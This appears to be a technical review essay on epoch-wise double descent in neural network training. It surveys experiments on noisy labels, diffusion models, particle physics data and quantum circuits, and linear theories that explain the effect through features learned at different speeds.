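Loss behaves differently because it can rise on a noisy test set as the network grows more confident, even if the network classifies every image correctly. For example, a network might distinguish airplanes from ships perfectly but be tested on a set where 10% of the labels are wrong. If it gives each correct class a probability of 0.90, its mean loss is about 0.33. If that probability grows to 0.99, the loss rises to 0.47, because the wrongly labelled images add far more to it. On clean labels, the same change would have cut the loss from 0.11 to 0.01.

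The loss would fall again if the network later became less sure, which is plausible here because the noise went in one direction only. In the noisy held-out set, 30 of the 180 ships had the label "airplane", so the best probability of "airplane" for a typical ship was one in six, not zero. A network that memorised similar mistakes in its training set could move towards this value. Accuracy curves would be needed to tell whether the network's classifications ever got worse.

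The seizure data are a more natural case of noise in both the training and test sets. Clinicians had noted the times of seizures in free text, and Dubost and colleagues treated the 30 minutes before each seizure as a warning period, although its real length varies between patients. They trained a separate network for each of nine patients, using recordings of brain activity. The loss curve showed a double descent for six patients, fell smoothly for one, and rose without recovering for two. Each patient had only about 17 pre-seizure recordings on average, split between training and testing, so a few unusual recordings could strongly affect any one curve.

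### Class balance or dataset size?

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (Vigl and Heinrich, 2025) reports epoch-wise double descent in one version of a dataset but not in another. The data are simulated particle collisions released by ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. A three-layer network had to sort the collisions into four classes: a hypothetical process involving supersymmetric particles and three known processes that can look similar.

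Vigl and Heinrich trained networks on 800,000 collisions divided equally among the classes, then on 7 million collisions in the proportions of the full simulation. Large networks showed epoch-wise double descent in test loss when trained on the larger, unbalanced set, but not on the balanced one. Vigl and Heinrich hypothesize that imbalance changes how quickly the network learns different features, which makes the loss rise and fall.

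The comparison can't isolate the effect of balance, because the two training sets also differ in size by a factor of almost nine. With batches of 128, an epoch takes about 54,700 parameter updates on the larger set and 6,250 on the smaller, balanced one. After the same number of epochs, the network trained on balanced data has had far fewer updates, so its dip might come later.

Size alone may not be responsible. A larger dataset is harder to memorise, which should delay or prevent the dip. When Dubost and colleagues increased their training set from 300 to 3,000 images and kept 10% of the labels wrong, the double descent disappeared. They note that bigger epochs also mean fewer measurements per update, so this could be aliasing again. If larger datasets do suppress the dip, it should have been more likely with the 800,000 collisions than with the 7 million. It appeared with the 7 million,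 which is weak evidence for imbalance as a cause.

Class imbalance could also change the measured test loss without affecting how the network learns. If each test set has the same class proportions as its training set, the most common processes dominate the average loss in the unbalanced case. A hump confined to one common class would then be easy to see, but it might be hidden if all classes were weighted equally. Separate loss curves for the four classes would show whether this is happening. Training on 800,000 collisions in their natural proportions and comparing the curves by number of updates could separate the effect of class balance from that of dataset size.

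### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets, a kind of convolutional network common in image generation, on 2,048 small greyscale photographs of faces. They gave each photograph eight fixed noise patterns, which made 16,384 training pairs, and trained for 2 million updates, or more than 15,000 passes over the pairs.

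The curves took three forms, in the same order as the 2019 image classifiers:

- Below width 16, test loss fell throughout.
- From width 16 to 64, it fell and then rose.
- From width 96 upwards, it fell until about update 10,000, rose, and fell again.

The first descent and the rise were almost the same at every width where both occurred. Only the second descent depended strongly on width, and it was steeper in wider networks. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so the 16,384 pairs contain about 16.8 million noise values to fit. A network of width 96 has more parameters than that, roughly 60 million.

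Width and training time were partly interchangeable. When Urfin and colleagues plotted test loss against width, the peak moved to narrower networks as training went on. Some of the medium networks might therefore have recovered if trained for more than 2 million updates.

Despite the late recovery, stopping at the lowest test loss gave better results than training to the end. A diffusion model that fits its data too well learns to reproduce the training photographs, and Urfin and colleagues argue that every sufficiently expressive diffusion model eventually moves in that direction.

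The fixed noise patterns also matter. Researchers usually draw new noise every time the network sees an image, so it has no fixed noise to memorise. Urfin and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Pierre Marion and Yu-Han Wu trained U-Nets this way. The test loss showed no double descent, but measures of the distance between generated and real images did. These measures peaked when the network began to memorise its training images.

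### Small quantum networks

A quantum neural network is a circuit of adjustable operations on quantum bits, with a final measurement as its output. In *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks*, Pranjić, Roth and Tutschku (2026) trained circuits with two quantum bits and one to ten layers to separate 100 points from two concentric circles. The paper describes no label noise.

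The paper describes one training run in detail, and it fits grokking better than double descent. A three-layer circuit's training error was below 10% by epoch 184, when its test error was about 30%. Both errors then stayed constant until around epoch 3,400. The test error fell below 10% at epoch 5,477 and later reached zero. The paper reports that deeper circuits frequently get worse before they recover, but for this run it describes a plateau in test error rather than a rise.

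The test points are also a problem, because they do not come from the same distribution as the training points. To make the test sensitive, Pranjić and colleagues placed them close to the ideal boundary between the circles, where a small shift in the learned boundary changes many answers. Even a clear fall, rise and fall would therefore not meet the usual definition of double descent.

They trained 128 circuits at each depth for 100,000 epochs. Every circuit with seven or more layers generalised at some point, but many circuits with more than four layers had a high test error again by the end. During this late rise in test error, the training loss stayed flat while the weights kept growing. A small penalty on the size of the weights largely prevented the rise. Test error can therefore recover and then worsen again without any visible change in the training loss.

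### Is added label noise necessary?

Epoch-wise double descent doesn't require label noise, but in image classification it is faint or absent without it. Neither Nakkiran and colleagues nor Stephenson and Lee found a second descent over epochs in clean image data. Kodryan and colleagues, however, report peaks in test error in runs on clean CIFAR-10, though these are much less apparent than with 20% label noise.

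The clearest case without added noise is a second experiment by Vigl and Heinrich. They trained small transformers on 40,000 jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. The task was to predict each jet's momentum across the beam from the tracks its particles left in the detector. Training lasted up to 4,000 epochs. The test loss fell, rose as the network began to overfit, and fell again once the network had memorised the training set, but it did not drop below its first minimum.

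The training targets in this experiment are exact, because they come from a simulation, but the inputs probably don't determine them. Only charged particles leave tracks, so part of a jet's momentum is missing from the network's input. The diffusion experiment is similar, since nobody can recover the exact noise from a noisy photograph. In both cases the network can't predict part of the target from the input, so it can fit that part only by memorising it. Deliberately wrong labels have the same effect, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that label noise is a proxy for misspecification.

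As well as unpredictable targets, the network needs something useful left to learn after it has started to memorise. Unpredictable targets alone did not produce a double descent in the balanced collisions, which had the same overlapping classes as the unbalanced ones, or in CIFAR-100, which has ambiguous labels. Stern and colleagues found evidence of useful late learning in image classifiers trained with label noise. Most of the examples the networks memorised late in training had correct labels, which would explain why test accuracy rose again. They conclude that the networks were learning difficult but general patterns from the clean examples at the same time as irrelevant features of the noisy ones.

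Differences within the training data may be enough to produce extra peaks in test error, even when the targets contain no noise. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, analysed a linear model trained on two groups of examples that follow the same rule. The inputs of one group are much smaller, as if two hospitals had recorded the same measurements in different units. With 300 large-input examples, 700 small-input examples and more than 1,000 input dimensions, test error peaks when the model has about 300 features and again at 1,000. Each additional group adds another peak if its scale is well separated from the others. These peaks appear as model size varies, so they only indirectly support Vigl and Heinrich's idea that an uneven mixture of classes can make test loss rise and fall during training.

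## How can learning at different speeds make error fall twice?

Test error can fall twice when a model learns some features quickly and others slowly. Learning the fast features lowers the error, and overfitting them raises it again. Meanwhile, the model is still learning the slow features, and if they are useful enough, they bring the error down a second time. This is clearest in linear models, because formulas give their test error at every step of training.

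### The linear regression account

Heckel and Yilmaz, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, analysed linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of input features. They assume that a rule of the same form produced the labels:

y = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + … + θ_d x_d + noise

The features are independent, and feature x_i has mean zero, variance σ_i² and true coefficient θ_i. The label noise has variance σ². The training set has *n* examples, many more than the *d* features. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero.

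With this many examples the features barely interact, so each coefficient can be followed separately. Let e_i(t) be the error in coefficient *i* after *t* steps, meaning the estimate minus the true value. It starts at −θ_i and changes at each step as follows:

e_i(t+1) = (1 − ησ_i²) e_i(t) + η g_i

Here η is the step size, and g_i is the chance correlation between feature *i* and the label noise in this particular training set. The factor (1 − ησ_i²) shrinks the existing error, while ηg_i pushes the coefficient towards fitting the noise. The push is the same at every step because the training set never changes. After *t* steps,

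e_i(t) = −θ_i (1 − ησ_i²)^t + (g_i/σ_i²) (1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^t)

An error of e_i in a coefficient adds σ_i² e_i² to the expected squared test error. Over many training sets, g_i averages zero and has variance σ_i²σ²/n, so squaring and averaging gives feature *i*'s contribution:

U_i(t) = σ_i²θ_i² (1 − ησ_i²)^(2t) + (σ²/n) (1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^t)²

The total test error is σ² plus the sum of the U_i(t). The term in U_i that contains θ_i is the squared bias for feature i. It comes from signal the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks from σ_i²θ_i² to zero. The term that contains σ²/n is the variance. It comes from noise the model has fitted, and it grows from zero to σ²/n.

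To see why U_i is U-shaped, write S for σ_i²θ_i², v for σ²/n and p for (1 − ησ_i²)^t, the share of the coefficient still to be learned. Then

U = S p² + v (1 − p)²

During training p falls from 1 towards 0. Near p = 1, a little learning removes a lot of signal error and adds almost no noise, so U falls. Near p = 0, almost no signal is left to learn and further learning mostly adds noise, so U rises towards v. The only minimum is at p = v/(S + v), where U equals Sv/(S + v). Without label noise, v is zero and U only falls.

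A single feature therefore can't produce a double descent, but two features can if their minima come at different times. The timing depends mainly on ησ_i², so with a shared step size, the model learns high-variance features first.

### A worked example

Heckel and Yilmaz plot a case with two features, both trained with a step size of 0.05. The fast feature has θ = 1.5 and σ = 1, and the slow one has θ = 10 and σ = 0.15. At each step, the unlearned share shrinks by 5% for the fast feature and by 0.11% for the slow one. Both contribute the same signal, S = 2.25, because the slow feature's large coefficient offsets its small variance. The table uses the illustrative value σ²/n = 2 and leaves out the constant σ².

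| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 77 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Long run | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At step 16, the error from the fast feature is close to its minimum, while the model has learned less than 2% of the slow feature. By step 77, the model has fitted nearly all of the noise in the fast feature, so the error from that feature can hardly rise further. The model has learned only 8% of the slow feature, and the total error now falls as it learns more. The total error reaches its lowest point at step 670, then rises again as the model overfits the slow feature too. A run that ended at step 1,000 would finish with an error of 3.15 and look like an ordinary double descent.

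The hump appears only with enough noise. If σ²/n is 0.7 instead of 2, the sum falls steadily until the slow feature starts to overfit. At 0.8 there is a small hump. The noise threshold that Stephenson and Lee saw in image classifiers could have a similar cause, since with too little noise, overfitting the fast features adds less error than learning the slow ones removes.

For the error to fall noticeably a second time, the slow feature must also contribute enough to it. If the slow feature's coefficient were 1.5, like the fast feature's, learning it could lower the error by only about 0.001. This may help explain why Chauvin's linear network had a single minimum when its weights started at zero. That network had to reproduce the input signal, so the directions it learned slowly were also the ones that contributed least to the error.

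Stopping early can't fully solve the problem, because no single step is good for both features. At step 16 the model has missed most of the slow feature, and at step 670 it has overfitted the fast one. Heckel and Yilmaz show that separate step sizes can make all the minima coincide at a chosen step T:

η_i = (1/σ_i²) (1 − (v/(S_i + v))^(1/T))

The fast feature reaches its minimum after about 14.7 steps. Setting T to that value leaves its step size at 0.05 and raises the slow feature's to 0.05/0.0225, or about 2.22. The two curves are then identical, and their sum has one minimum of about 2.12, compared with a lowest value of 3.06 when the step sizes are equal. Choosing these values exactly requires knowing the true coefficients and variances, so in practice people would have to tune the step sizes, as Heckel and Yilmaz later did for the layers of deep networks.

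### What the regression formula leaves out

This model has far fewer parameters than training examples, so it never fits its noisy labels exactly, and the hump can't come from crossing the interpolation threshold. Interpolation could still be a cause in image classifiers.

The same assumption limits how large the hump can be, so the formula explains the shape of a curve better than its size. All the noise contributions together add at most dσ²/n, which is a small fraction of σ² when *n* is much larger than *d*. With 100 examples, the table's σ²/n = 2 means that σ² is 200, and the error measured against noisy test labels would move only between about 203 and 204.5. Measuring against clean labels removes the constant σ² and makes the hump easy to see, but the coefficients are still fitting a target that is mostly noise.

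The variance term in the formula only grows, so the second descent has to come from falling bias. Heckel and Yilmaz measured bias and variance in the five-layer convolutional network from the 2019 experiments and found that variance kept growing during training, as the formula predicts. But in model-wise double descent, variance usually rises and then falls as the model gets larger. This difference is good evidence that the two patterns can have different causes, although rising variance alone does not show that the network contains separate fast and slow features.

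### Noise in the fast directions only

In Advani and Saxe's formula for a linear network, the network also learns different directions at different speeds, yet their example curve has only one minimum. This is because noise in the slow directions adds more to test error in their setup than in the regression above. In that regression, a slow feature also varies little in the test set, so an error in its coefficient has little effect. Advani and Saxe's inputs vary equally in every direction on average, and the speeds differ only because of chance variation in the training sample. An error in a slow direction therefore adds as much to test error as an equal error in a fast one, and the noise in the slowest directions outweighs any late gain from learning them.

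Stephenson and Lee kept inputs of this kind but changed the noise. They take N examples with D normally distributed inputs. An eigenvalue *x* measures how much the training inputs happen to vary along a direction, and the average eigenvalue is 1. Label noise enters only the directions where *x* is at least 1, which are the ones that the model learns quickly. The expected test error after *t* steps is then, up to a constant factor,

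E(t) = ∫ (1 − ηx)^(2t) p(x) dx + s ∫_(x≥1) (1/x) (1 − (1 − ηx)^t)² p(x) dx

Here *s* is the noise variance, and p(x) is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes how the eigenvalues are spread in large random datasets. As before, the two parts are the unlearned signal and the fitted noise. The error before training is 1.

When D equals N, the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4, and about 61% of the directions have eigenvalues below 1 and are free of noise. The error eventually settles at about 0.22*s*. If the noise affected every direction, the error would grow without limit, because some eigenvalues are arbitrarily close to zero. That growth is the peak seen when model size varies, so assuming that the slow directions are noise-free makes a second descent over time possible but also removes the model-wise peak. Stephenson and Lee note that both effects can occur together if the slow directions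 contain a little noise.

The error follows one of their four types of curve, depending on *s* and the ratio D/N. With little noise, the error only falls. With more noise, a ratio far from 1 gives a lasting rise, and a ratio near 1 gives a double descent. The double descent ends at its lowest point if the noise is moderate, but not if it is heavy.

The ratio of D to N has to be near 1 for two reasons. When D is much smaller than N, the model learns all directions at similar speeds, so the minima are too close together to separate. At a ratio of 0.1, for example, the eigenvalues run from about 0.47 to 1.73. When D is more than four times N, every eigenvalue is either zero or greater than 1. The model learns nothing in the directions with eigenvalue zero, and every direction it can learn has noise, so no clean signal remains for it to learn slowly.

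The model predicts that double descent disappears in very large networks, but Stephenson and Lee did not observe this in ResNet18. The network size above which it should disappear depends partly on where they put the cut-off for noise, so not finding this limit in a real network is weak evidence against the rest of their explanation.

When noise is heavy, stopping at the first minimum is better than training to the end, because the final error grows in proportion to *s*. When D equals N and *s* is above about 4.6, a fully trained model is worse than an untrained one, even though it has learned the slow directions perfectly. Stopping at the first minimum avoids most of the error that noise adds. But it abruptly becomes a bad choice at the lower noise threshold, where double descent begins. Just below that threshold, error falls throughout training, so a rule that stops at the first minimum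 lets the run finish. Just above it, a new minimum appears earlier in training, and the same rule stops there and misses the much lower error at the end.

The restriction on noise is the weakest part of the model. Stephenson and Lee report that noise spread equally over all directions never gives an epoch-wise double descent in their setup. They argue informally that randomly relabelling some examples affects some directions more than others, but they leave open which noise model is right for deep networks. The model also uses squared error, and they extend it to cross-entropy only in a limiting case with heavily smoothed labels, where the two losses lead to almost the same training equations.

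### Unlearned features can act as noise

*Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a linear model can have a double descent even without label noise. It uses a teacher–student setup, in which a linear teacher model generates the labels and a linear student model learns from them. The teacher's inputs all have the same variance, but the student receives them rescaled, with one group multiplied by σ_1 and the rest by a smaller number σ_2. The student therefore learns the first group faster.

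Two numbers are enough to give the student's test error on clean labels:

E = ½ (1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and Q measures the size of the student's weights, both after allowing for the rescaling. An untrained student has R = Q = 0 and an error of 0.5. A perfect student has R = Q = 1 and an error of 0. The error rises whenever Q grows more than twice as fast as R, because the student is adding weight that mostly doesn't match the teacher.

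To calculate R and Q during training, Pezeshki and colleagues use the approximation that stopping after *t* steps gives nearly the same weights as training to the end with a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) on large weights. The penalty weakens as *t* grows, and the rescaling makes it weaken sooner for the fast group. They then apply the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data when the model and the training set are both large. The results matched simulations with 100 features, 70 of them fast, and 150 training examples.

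For that setup, the formulas give the following curve if the fast group finishes learning before the slow group gets started:

1. The error falls from 0.5 to about 0.23 as the student learns the fast group.
2. It rises to about 0.28 as the student overfits that group.
3. It falls to zero as the student learns the slow group.

The labels have no noise, but the student overfits the part of them that comes from the slow features, which makes up 30% of their variance. With only 150 examples, the fast features correlate with this part by chance, and the student uses them to fit it until it has learned the slow features. At the peak error of 0.28, the missing slow features account for 0.15 and the spurious fitting for about 0.13. As the student learns the slow features, there is less left over to fit, and the fast coefficients return to their correct values.

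This is a mathematical example of Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that label noise stands in for anything that is hard for the model to describe, although here the difficulty is only temporary. The example also differs from Heckel and Yilmaz's regression, where an overfitted feature never recovers because the features don't interact.

The gap between the two learning speeds affects whether an observer sees the second descent. Pezeshki and colleagues describe this gap by the ratio κ = σ_1/σ_2. At κ = 100,000, the slow group learns so slowly that the error rises and seems to stay high, just as in ordinary overfitting. At smaller ratios, the second descent comes soon enough to observe. Their main example uses κ = 100, which they describe as making some features 100 times faster. However, their formulas multiply time by σ_i², so the actual ratio of speeds is 10,000. A moderate difference in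 the scale of two features can therefore make the wait between the two descents very long.

The linear model was compared with ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, using 50 random seeds and several strengths of weight decay. In the ResNets, strong weight decay prevented overfitting, moderate weight decay gave a U-shaped curve, and weak weight decay gave a double descent. The linear model shows the same three behaviors as weight decay weakens. In its formulas, weight decay is added to 1/(ηt), so the total penalty never falls below the weight decay, and a student with strong weight decay never learns the slow features.

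The comparison supports the account only qualitatively. The network's curves show classification error with label noise, while the model's show squared error. Nobody identified which features the ResNet18 learned quickly or slowly. A network whose capacity to memorise wrong labels depended on weight decay could produce similar curves, so the match doesn't rule out the explanation based on interpolation. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that explaining finer details of training would need non-linear models with several layers.

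### What a second layer changes

All of these models have one layer of adjustable weights, and the speed of learning depends only on the inputs. Olmin and Lindsten, in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, studied what happens when there are two. The network's output is still a linear function of its input, but its effective weight along each direction is now a product, z = ab, with one factor from each layer. This changes how fast the weight moves:

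dz/dt = √(γ² + 4η²z²) · (c − λz)

Here λ is the variance of the input along that direction, and *c* measures how strongly the input and output vary together along it. The learning rates of the two layers combine into η, and γ is a constant that depends on the difference between the layers at the start. The weight converges to c/λ at a rate of √(γ²λ² + 4η²c²).

At one extreme, the first layer is frozen, so η is zero and the rate is |γ|λ, as in ordinary regression. At the other, the layers start out balanced, so γ is zero and the rate is 2ηc, which doesn't depend on the input variance. A direction there can be learned slowly just because it is weakly related to the target.

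For example, take two directions with the same input variance, λ = 1, and let *c* be 2.5 for one and 0.25 for the other. In a one-layer model that starts near zero, both weights get halfway to their final values at about the same time. In a balanced two-layer network with starting weights of 0.01, the direction with the smaller *c* takes about 5.8 times as long as the other to get halfway. Olmin and Lindsten likewise found in simulations that increasing the difference in *c* produced double descent only when both layers were learning, whereas increasing the difference in λ could produce it in both kinds of model.

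They also derived a necessary condition for double descent in these models. Each direction's error curve has at most one minimum. If two such curves both bend upwards between their minima, their sum does too, and a curve that bends upwards can't contain a hump. For double descent to occur, at least one curve must therefore have an inflection point, where its curvature changes direction, between the two minima.

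In a one-layer model, error can fall twice only if the damage from overfitting the fast direction starts to level off before the slow direction reaches its best point. In a two-layer network, it can also happen another way. The network's weights grow very slowly while they are small, so a direction's error can stay almost flat for a while and then drop. The slow direction's error may then still be falling at an increasing rate after the fast direction's error has passed its minimum.

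For one-layer models that start at zero, the condition has a simple form. Let ρ be the share of a direction's final weight that comes from fitting noise. Then double descent requires

ln(2/ρ_fast) < (λ_fast/λ_slow) · ln(1/ρ_slow)

When ρ is 0.5 for the fast direction and 0.8 for the slow one, the inequality holds only if the fast direction has at least 6.2 times the input variance of the slow one. If the slow direction is less noisy, with ρ at 0.1, the inequality holds even when the variances are equal. But directions with equal variance learn at the same speed in this model, so their errors add up to a single U-shaped curve. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and double descent requires both different speeds and suitable amounts of noise.

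Olmin and Lindsten had to make strong assumptions to get these results. They assumed that the true rule is linear, the training set is large enough to estimate the input variances accurately, and the training steps are very small. They also chose starting weights that keep the directions from interacting. The directions do interact in an ordinary network, and Olmin and Lindsten expect this to create new kinds of double descent. They derived approximate equations for deeper linear networks that lead to a similar condition, again without interactions between directions.

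Heckel and Yilmaz analysed a two-layer network differently, by approximating it with a linear model around its starting weights. Their network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They found an upper limit on its test error that, like the regression formula, consists of overlapping falling and rising terms. But an upper limit can fall twice even if the error itself doesn't. The proof also requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of training examples, although they say this requirement can be relaxed.

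Their simulation is more convincing than the limit itself. They trained such a network on data from a linear rule, without label noise, and its test error showed double descent when both layers had the same starting scale and step size. The directions it learned fastest belonged mostly to the second layer. By the same measurement at the start of training, the fastest directions in the five-layer convolutional network were also mainly in its last layer. Different layers may therefore play the role of fast and slow features in a real network.

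### Newer theory and the gap to deep networks

In *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, Borkar (2025) tried to explain the pattern without assuming a linear model. The loss depends strongly on one group of parameters, *x*, and weakly on another, *y*. Stochastic gradient descent first moves *x* to the best value for the current *y*, which produces the first descent. The gradient for *x* then becomes so small that both groups move at similar speeds, and the parameters zigzag along a narrow valley. Borkar argues that the errors from this zigzag build up and raise the loss. Much later, *y* moves slowly towards its own best value and *x* follows, which produces the second descent.

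Borkar describes the overall explanation as part rigorous and part qualitative. The theorem covers only where training ends up, and the argument for the rise in the middle is qualitative. A more basic problem is that the model has no separate training and test data. Borkar describes the pattern as a rise in training error, but in the standard experiments training error keeps falling while test error rises. Two speeds of descent on a single loss can't explain that difference unless training also fits something that doesn't carry over to new data.

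The linear theories also predict squared error, whereas most experiments report how many images a network classifies correctly. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) analyses accuracy itself, in networks that start with extremely small weights. Such a network can classify a large part of its training set correctly, then get many of those examples wrong, and later get them right again. The proposed cause is again that different directions grow at different rates, which is close to Olmin and Lindsten's analysis. But the result concerns training accuracy and depends on which class gets the highest output, so it doesn't show that the dip in test accuracy with noisy labels has the same cause. It does suggest that unequal speeds can lower accuracy without any overfitting.

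The largest gap is that these linear regressions have fixed features, and training only changes how much weight the model gives to each one. A deep network builds its own features, and they can get worse. Chou and colleagues tracked a network's internal features separately from its final layer during a double descent caused by label noise. While test accuracy was falling, the classes became harder to separate using those features. During the recovery, the final layer's updates followed the noisy training labels more closely than the clean ones. These measurements don't fit easily with the simplest version of the two-speed account, in which the recovery comes from learning useful features that were slow to develop. Useful learning could still have been happening at the same time, as Stern and colleagues concluded from their own experiments.

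## Can the dip be removed, and what does that say about its cause?

Researchers can remove the dip from image classifiers without correcting the wrong labels. They can train the network's later layers more slowly, delete fine detail from the training images, or recalculate the last layer at each checkpoint. These experiments are good evidence that unequal learning speeds help to cause epoch-wise double descent, but they don't rule out other causes.

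### Where the two explanations disagree

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the hump by effective model complexity, the number of samples that training can fit. In their account, test error may rise while this number is close to the size of the training set. Heckel and Yilmaz reject this explanation for epoch-wise double descent. They think the hump appears because some parts of a network learn, and overfit, sooner than others.

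Many experimental results fit both explanations. If every layer learns twice as fast, then under either explanation the network reaches interpolation and the hump appears in about half the time. The 2019 finding that the hump moves with the point of interpolation across optimisers and learning rates therefore does little to distinguish between them. The table compares four possible changes to training.

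| Change | If complexity is the cause | If unequal speeds are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up all layers equally | The hump comes earlier | The hump comes earlier |
| Slow the fast layers to match the others | The hump moves with the point of interpolation | The hump shrinks or vanishes |
| Delete useful features that the network learns slowly | The hump remains if the network still fits its training set | The second descent vanishes |
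| Add strong weight decay | The hump vanishes if the network can't fit its training set | The hump vanishes if the fast features can't overfit |

Only the two middle rows separate the explanations. The complexity column gives the plain reading of the hypothesis, whose exact wording is more permissive.

### Slowing the later layers

Heckel and Yilmaz trained the five-layer convolutional network (CNN) from the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. It has four convolutional layers and a fully connected last layer, which turns their output into scores for the ten classes. When all layers used the same step size, test error showed a double descent. Using a smaller step size for only the last layer removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error reached during training.

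They had a reason to single out the last layer, which came from a measurement on the untrained network. The Jacobian J is a matrix of derivatives. It records how much the network's output on each training example changes when each weight changes slightly. A standard decomposition splits it into separate directions:

J = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each u_i is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, v_i is the combination of weights that produces it, and σ_i is how strongly v_i affects u_i. If the network behaves like a linear model near its starting weights and trains on squared loss, it learns the directions with large σ_i first, just as linear regression learns high-variance features first.

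Each v_i has one entry per weight, so its squared length can be split between the convolutional layers and the last layer. In the CNN, the large σ_i belonged mostly to the last layer. The last layer therefore learns much faster than the others at the start of training, and giving it a smaller step size brings its speed closer to theirs.

Their simulated two-layer network behaved the same way. Cutting the second layer's step size from 0.00008 to 0.000001 removed the double descent and lowered the test error. Smaller starting weights in the first layer also removed it, with no change to the step sizes. Smaller first-layer weights shrink the outputs passed to the second layer, which shrinks the second layer's gradients and slows its learning. Two ways of slowing the same layer had the same effect, which suggests that double descent depends on how fast the layers learn relative to each other.

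Heckel and Yilmaz reduced the step size of the later half of ResNet18's layers. They say in one part of the paper that this mitigated double descent and in another that it eliminated it. They concluded from this intervention that the later layers learn faster than the early ones, but they present no Jacobian measurement with this result.

The Jacobian evidence for the CNN also describes only the start of training, and the derivatives can change a lot afterwards. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) compared a small digit classifier with two linear approximations of it. One kept the derivatives from the starting weights, and the other updated them at every step, which reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude. The layer that learns fastest in the first epoch may therefore no longer be the fastest when test error starts to rise.

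### Bias and variance during training

Heckel and Yilmaz found that the CNN's variance kept rising even during the second descent. As model size increases, by contrast, variance peaks and then falls. This continued rise during training counts against the usual intuition behind the complexity explanation, that a network is most sensitive to its wrong labels when it has only just fitted them. The hypothesis itself makes no claim about variance, so the measurement doesn't refute it.

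The bias measurement is also a problem for Heckel and Yilmaz's explanation. In their linear formula, the bias of each feature only falls, so the total can't rise, but in the CNN the bias fell, rose and fell again. (One sentence in the appendix swaps the bias and variance results, but the main text agrees with the caption on the variance.) A simple sum of fast and slow features therefore doesn't describe this network, even though the intervention based on the formula worked.

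### Deleting fine detail from the images

Stephenson and Lee removed the features they expected a network to learn slowly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. Principal component analysis finds the patterns, called components, along which images vary and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. In CIFAR-10, the largest components are mostly broad areas of light and colour, and the smaller ones add finer detail. In a linear model trained on the raw pixels, gradient descent learns the small components last.

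They kept only the largest components of the training images, left the test images unchanged, and trained ResNet18 with ten random seeds. The paper gives the label noise as 10% in one place and 20% in another. The double descent weakened as they removed more components and vanished when 100 remained, although those 100 still accounted for 90% of the variance. Test performance also got considerably worse, so the deleted detail had been useful.

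The network could still fit the reduced training set, including its wrong labels. On a plain reading of the complexity explanation, the hump should have remained, so this result favours the explanation based on unequal learning speeds.

The first of two reasons for caution is that the network was trained on blurred images but tested on sharp ones, so the training and test sets no longer came from the same distribution. This mismatch may explain some of the lost accuracy, and perhaps some of the change in the curve. Blurring the test images in the same way would have checked this.

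The shape of the remaining curve also matters, and the text says only that the double descent disappears. If slow features cause the second descent, deleting them should leave a lasting rise in test error, because the network still overfits the fast features and has nothing useful left to learn. A test error that fell throughout would need another explanation. The slow-feature explanation also depends on a deep network learning small components last, which is an assumption because the network builds its own features from the pixels.

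### Recalculating the last layer

The other method Stephenson and Lee tried doesn't reduce accuracy. They trained ResNet18 normally for *t* epochs and then replaced the weights of its last layer with

W = YΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁺

Here Φ holds the 512 features that the rest of the network computes for each training image, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. Y holds the training labels, written as 9 for the labelled class and −1 for each of the other nine. The formula gives the least-squares fit to the noisy labels. This fit approximates the weights that the last layer would eventually reach if it trained alone, assuming heavily smoothed labels, as in their linear analysis.

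The recalculated layer removed the double descent at every noise level tested, from 0 to 40%. With label noise, it also gave a lower test error than standard training, which approached its final error very slowly. Without label noise, the two methods did equally well.

The recalculated weights never feed back into training, so the earlier layers are the same with either method. So even at the top of the hump, the network's features can support a good classifier, and much of the extra error comes from how the last layer uses them. This is hard to reconcile with Chou and colleagues' finding that the features themselves separated the classes less well during the dip.

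Heckel and Yilmaz removed the hump in test error by slowing the last layer, while Stephenson and Lee removed it by moving that layer straight to its end point. Layers learning at different speeds can explain both results. Slowing the last layer makes all the layers reach their best points at about the same time. Moving it straight to its end point skips the fall and rise in error that it would otherwise cause, leaving only the gradual improvement of the earlier layers.

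But the recalculated layer may also work for a reason unrelated to speed, by averaging out many wrong labels that the trained layer had memorised. Least squares with 512 features and 50,000 images can fit only about 1% of purely random variation in the labels, unless the features already encode it. Training the last layer to convergence on the original, unsmoothed labels would help to separate the two explanations.

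### Weight decay

Pezeshki and colleagues found that weight decay can remove the second descent or the whole hump in ResNet18. Both explanations can account for this, since decay may limit how much of the training set the network can fit, or it may hold back the slow features. Comparing training errors would help distinguish them, because only the complexity explanation requires the runs with a U-shaped test error to stop near interpolation.

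An ordinary amount of weight decay may not remove the dip. Nakkiran and colleagues trained the CNN with a weight decay of 0.0005, and it still showed epoch-wise double descent.

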